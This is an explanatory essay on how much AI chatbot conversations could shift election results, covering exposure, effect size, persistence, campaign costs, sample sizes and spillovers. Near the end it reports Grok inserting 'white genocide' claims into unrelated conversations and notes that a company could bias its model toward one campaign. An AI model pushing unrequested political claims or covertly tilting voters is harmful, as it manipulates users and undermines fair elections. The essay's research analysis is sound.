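Suppose a million people vote in a race between Adams and Baker that would be a tie without AI. A tenth of the voters discuss the race with a chatbot. The conversations raise the share of those 100,000 people voting for Adams by 3 percentage points, and the whole effect lasts until they vote. Adams gains 3,000 votes, so her share of the total vote rises from 50% to 50.3%.

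If all 3,000 would otherwise have voted for Baker, she gains 3,000 votes and he loses 3,000, so she wins by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 points. If the conversations instead brought 3,000 extra supporters to the polls, she wins by 3,000, or about 0.3 points.

The 3 points are votes, which experiments rarely measure. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes of conversation shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. That shift would amount to 3.9 votes per hundred people only if their stated likelihoods were accurate, so that ten people who each reported a 10% chance of voting for Harris cast one vote for her on average.

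Each input could plausibly be quite different:

| | Low | Example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who have a relevant conversation | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| Average effect on them | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift in vote share | 0.012 points | 0.3 points | 0.75 points |
| Votes gained per million | 120 | 3,000 | 7,500 |

The exposure figures roughly match the 4.5% of British adults who had used AI to help decide whom to vote for and the 15% of US registered voters who expected to ask a chatbot about candidates. The high effect is based on *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), which reports that persuasive chatbots often moved opposing voters by 10 points or more. If half the users are opponents who move 10 points and the rest don't move, the average shift is 5 points. The low effect is a guess.

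The range for any one input changes the total between three- and fivefold, and the ranges together change it more than sixtyfold.

### How much of the effect lasts

The third input depends on when people ask. Someone who asked a chatbot about her ballot in August may have gone back to her earlier view by the time she votes, while someone who asks in the queue at the polling station has little time to forget the answer. In Claude's logs, the share of conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September.

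How much of a persuasive effect lasts also depends on how researchers measure opinion. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Support rose by about 13 points, and about 5 of those points (38%) remained five weeks later. On a scale that averaged three related questions and counted degrees of agreement, 57% of the effect remained. The difference may come from the extra questions or from the finer scale, but anyone who needs a single figure for persistence has to choose between the two percentages.

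The rate at which an effect fades in the first weeks is a poor guide to how much remains months later. If an effect kept shrinking to 38% of its size every five weeks, almost nothing would be left after ten months. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months (confidence interval 3% to 26%). The two studies covered different issues, but together they suggest that most of an effect fades quickly and the rest slowly.

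A temporary change in opinion can lead to a lasting decision. If a conversation with a chatbot makes a student enthusiastic about nursing for two weeks, and she registers for a nursing degree in the second week, she may be a nurse long after she has forgotten the conversation.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues calculate a total for political campaigns in a framework published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science in 2026. They build on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that a voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

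To study acceptance, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuasion. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the tuition policy was as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models might be more persuasive.

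To measure reception, they bought ads on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They also priced unskippable YouTube video ads and conversations on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters it could persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 |
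| Meta ad inviting a chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
| Meta ad offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
| Paid chat on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |

Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation had an effect of 5 points, that would amount to about 57,000 votes. In the formula, exposure is 0.9% and the effect is 5 points, so the total shifts by about 0.04 points.

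The finding that chatbots are cheaper per vote depends almost entirely on Chen and colleagues' assumption that YouTube ads would keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The lowest answer was 1%, the median was 14% and the highest was 60%. At the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The ads would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if they kept just over 2% of their experimental effect.

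People who choose to chat may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so a smaller discount for chatbots is reasonable. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta, so applying no discount is probably too generous. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who came to support a policy, and nobody observed a vote.

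### Could shifts this small matter?

Simon cites these costs in his case for caution. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he writes that people are skeptical of political messages and find reasons to discount information they disagree with. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, review the 2024 elections and conclude that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to an impression that real-world effects are weak than to the experiments, and places AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion.

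These arguments apply best to a campaign that has to find an audience for its chatbot, and less well to voters like Adam Johnson, who seek help from a chatbot that isn't campaigning for anyone. The invented election mixes the two cases, since its 10% exposure resembles the share of people who seek help, while its 3-point effect resembles what deliberate persuasion achieves. Combining these figures probably makes the total too high.

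The evidence from 2024 is also weaker now because far more people use chatbots. Looking back at the 2024 results also could not have revealed an effect of 0.3 points.

Velez and colleagues found little covert persuasion, but they write that effects of this size could still matter in a close election, and that opportunities for such persuasion may grow as people use AI for more of their lives. About six million people voted in Florida in the 2000 presidential election. The low case in the table would have moved about 700 votes there, more than George W. Bush's margin of 537.

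Exposure could grow without voters seeking out a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. If 30% of voters in the invented election had a relevant conversation, the shift would be 0.9 points. This assumes the additional voters are as easy to persuade as the first 10%, but some of them would avoid politics and stop reading after one message.

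### How many people it takes to see a small effect

Researchers could measure the total directly instead of multiplying, if they had enough people. The number they need depends on how much two groups would differ by chance.

Suppose a share *p* of each group votes for Adams, and each group has *n* people. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for the difference between the groups. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For that, the true effect *d* has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

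*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*², or about 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

In a close race, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so each group needs about 4/*d*² people:

| Effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.3 points | 440,000 |
| 0.1 point | 4 million |

In the invented election, a conversation has an effect of 3 points, but only a tenth of voters have one, so the average effect across all voters is 0.3 points. An experiment on just that tenth would need a hundredth as many people as an experiment on all voters. Researchers therefore measure exposure and effect separately and multiply them.

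In the basic income experiment, for example, the standard error on the yes/no question about a payment of $1,500 a month was 1.36 points, so the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was about 3.8 points. Detecting the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated would have required about 14 times as many people, or some 37,000 respondents.

Measuring attitudes before the experiment reduces the required sample. If answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the sample by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 reduces it from 40,000 people per group to 14,400, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 7,600. Even with a correlation of 0.9, detecting an effect of 0.1 point would take 760,000 people per group.

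Pooling trials also helps. Twenty trials with 2,000 people in each group estimate an average effect as precisely as one trial with 40,000 in each group, provided that they all measure the same thing, which they often don't. Tadepalli describes an analysis of seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders, in which the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote one message. If true effects vary between trials with an SD of 2 points, the average of 16 trials has a standard error of at least 0.5 points, however many people each trial includes. Pooling also can't remove an error that the trials share, such as one caused by relying on paid participants who read every message.

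### What the multiplication leaves out

People repeat what a chatbot told them. Suppose each of the 100,000 users in the invented election tells two friends, and each friend moves a tenth as far as the user did. Adams then gains another 600 votes, a fifth more than the formula gives. In an experiment, the friends may be in the control group. The control group would then move too, making the AI's effect look smaller than it is.

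What people pass on may differ from what they come to believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but when participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the arguments against the theory had a large effect on the posts and the arguments for it had little. A total based only on beliefs would not reflect that difference.

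**Opposite influences.** The formula gives only the net shift. If a chatbot tends to mention the drawbacks of whichever candidate a user prefers, it could change thousands of votes and leave each candidate's total unchanged.

Suppose 100,000 voters each ask a different friend for advice, and each friend's bias raises or lowers the chance of a vote for Adams by 3 points, at random. The biases cancel almost completely, and their combined effect is usually fewer than 20 votes. If all the voters instead ask the same model, and it has a bias of the same size, the effect is 3,000 votes in one direction.

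An update can change that bias for everyone at once. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. An average effect from last year's experiments is weak evidence about a model that has changed since. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a company could give one campaign an advantage by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both campaigns have equal access to it.

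When places are limited, as with the Swiss apprenticeships, recommending one nursing program to 1,000 students can change many applications without adding any nurses, so multiplying the effect on one student by the number of students would give the wrong total.

Six in ten US adults already read AI summaries in search results, so it is getting hard to find a control group that doesn't use AI. Suppose an AI answer moves people 3 points, and researchers expose 90% of one group while 60% of the other group see such answers anyway. The groups will differ by only 0.9 points. Dividing by the 30-point difference in exposure recovers the 3-point effect, but the experiment needs about 11 times as many people as one that compares full exposure with none. The required sample grows without limit as the two exposure rates approach each other.

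Hiding the summaries, as Agarwal and Sen did with their browser extension, restores part of the contrast between people exposed to AI and people who are not. But people in the control group still talk to friends who read the summaries, and some of the articles they click on instead will have been written with AI. So the experiment can measure what one person would decide without the summaries while everyone else still has them.
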